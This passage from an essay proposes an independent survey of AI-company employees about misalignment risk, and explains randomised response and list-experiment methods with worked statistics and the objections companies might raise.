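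A useful survey would also ask staff to guess how many of their colleagues share their view. Coxon and Marks both made claims about what colleagues believe, and comparing the guesses with the real answers would show how well employees can judge this. If most staff at a company were worried but thought they were in a minority, that could easily explain their silence.

Breaking results down by seniority could test Marks's claim that senior employees are the most concerned. Each company has too few executives to report their results separately without identifying individuals, so the host would have to combine executives' results across companies. A rule against publishing figures for any group smaller than about 20 would protect small teams too, but it would also hide the results for some of the people outsiders are most curious about.

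### Randomised response

Even if an independent organization hosts the survey, some employees won't believe that their answers are private. The pressure to misreport may also run in opposite directions at different companies. At Anthropic, where the chief executive talks about catastrophe, an unworried engineer might feel awkward admitting it, while at Meta a worried one might. Suppose 40% of staff are worried at each of two companies. If a tenth of the unworried staff at the first claim to be worried, and a quarter of the worried staff at the second deny it, a direct question would produce figures of 46% and 30%, a false gap of 16 points.

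The statistician Stanley Warner published a way round this in 1965. Each person privately tosses two coins. If both land heads, they respond to the statement "I do not think misalignment is a serious catastrophic risk". Otherwise, they respond to "I think misalignment is a serious catastrophic risk". They record only "yes" or "no", so nobody else knows which statement they were answering.

Let *p* be the probability of getting the original statement, here 0.75, and let *π* be the share of staff who truly agree with it. A "yes" comes either from someone who agrees and got the original, or from someone who disagrees and got the opposite. The total share of "yes" answers, *λ*, is therefore

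λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for *π* gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If 40% say yes, then π = (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (1.50 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 30%. Counting people gives the same result. Of 400 respondents, about 300 get the original statement and 30% of them, or 90, say yes. The other 100 get the opposite and 70 of them say yes. That makes 160 yes answers out of 400, or 40%.

A manager who somehow saw one employee's "yes" would learn little from it, because only 90 of the 160 people who said yes, or about 56%, are worried. The employee can always explain the answer by saying that the coins came up heads.

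The coins add noise, which makes the estimate less precise. With *n* respondents its standard error is

√(λ(1 − λ) / n) / (2p − 1)

For 400 people, the standard error with randomised response is √(0.24 / 400) / 0.5, or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 40%. Asking the same number of people directly would give a standard error of 2.3 points and an interval from about 26% to 34%. Randomised response would need roughly 1,800 people to match that precision.

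The host can trade privacy for precision by changing *p*. The table assumes 400 respondents, 30% of whom truly agree.

| Probability of the original statement (*p*) | Expected "yes" answers | Standard error | Chance that someone who says yes agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a direct question) | 30% | 2.3 points | 100% |
| 0.90 | 34% | 3.0 points | 79% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 4.9 points | 56% |
| 0.60 | 46% | 12.5 points | 39% |

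At *p* = 0.5 half the answers are "yes" whatever people believe, and the survey measures nothing.

Comparing companies is harder still. With 400 direct answers from each of two companies, a survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 9 percentage points. With randomised response at *p* = 0.75, the difference would have to be about 19 points for the same chance. Randomised response could probably confirm a large gap between Anthropic and Google, but it would miss a modest one.

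The method also depends on people following the instructions. Some respondents dislike saying "yes" to anything that sounds alarming, whatever the coins show. If a tenth of them always answered "no", the 40% would fall to 36% and the estimate to 22%. Real coins are better than a random number on the host's website, because a suspicious engineer will assume the website keeps a record. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) found some evidence that the method works. They compared survey answers about a Mississippi abortion referendum with the official vote, and the method came closer than direct questions did.

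A list experiment also hides individual answers. The host splits staff into two groups at random and gives one group four harmless statements, such as "I work from home at least one day a week". The other group gets the same four plus the statement about misalignment. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% agree with the extra statement. This method is easier to explain than coin tosses but less precise. With 200 people in each group and typical variation in their counts, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points. Anyone who agrees with all five statements also reveals their view on misalignment, so the host should choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all four.

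The host could ask half of each company's sample the question directly and use randomised response for the rest. A difference between the halves larger than chance would produce would indicate how much staff at that company alter their answers when asked directly.

### What companies might object to

The weakest objection to the survey is the time it would take. If all 5,567 people LinkedIn listed at Anthropic in July spent ten minutes on it, the total would be about 930 hours, or roughly half of one employee's working year.

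Confidentiality is a fairer worry, since a competitor could learn a lot about a company's plans from a staff list sorted by role. But Anthropic gave METR headcount data, and a survey host could publish percentages without saying how many people work on what. The company should not be able to redact the survey's findings, as it could with METR's assessment, or veto their publication. If companies could suppress embarrassing results, the published results would overrepresent employers that look good. Companies could instead check the questions before the survey starts and comment on the findings afterwards.

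Executives may also fear a headline such as "A third of staff think AI could kill everyone", which would spread widely even if most of that third had chosen the lowest probability on offer. Publishing every company's results on the same day, with the full wording of the questions, would keep any one firm from getting all the attention, but it would not prevent careless reporting.

The lawyers' objections would be the hardest to meet. A company preparing to sell shares might have to tell investors that many of its engineers expect a catastrophe, and a plaintiff could quote the figure after an accident. Randomised response protects employees, but it doesn't reduce these risks to the employer. Competition law is easier to deal with, because each company could sign its own contract with the host, and the questions could cover what people believe but not whether rivals should slow down together.

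A company that agreed to take part could still try to steer the answers, for instance by reminding staff of the share price the day before they answer. Coin tosses can't correct for that, though a message to thousands of employees would probably leak. If one company refused, the host could name it and publish the other companies' results. The refusal would reveal little about its staff, because a general counsel would have good reasons to say no that are unrelated to misalignment.
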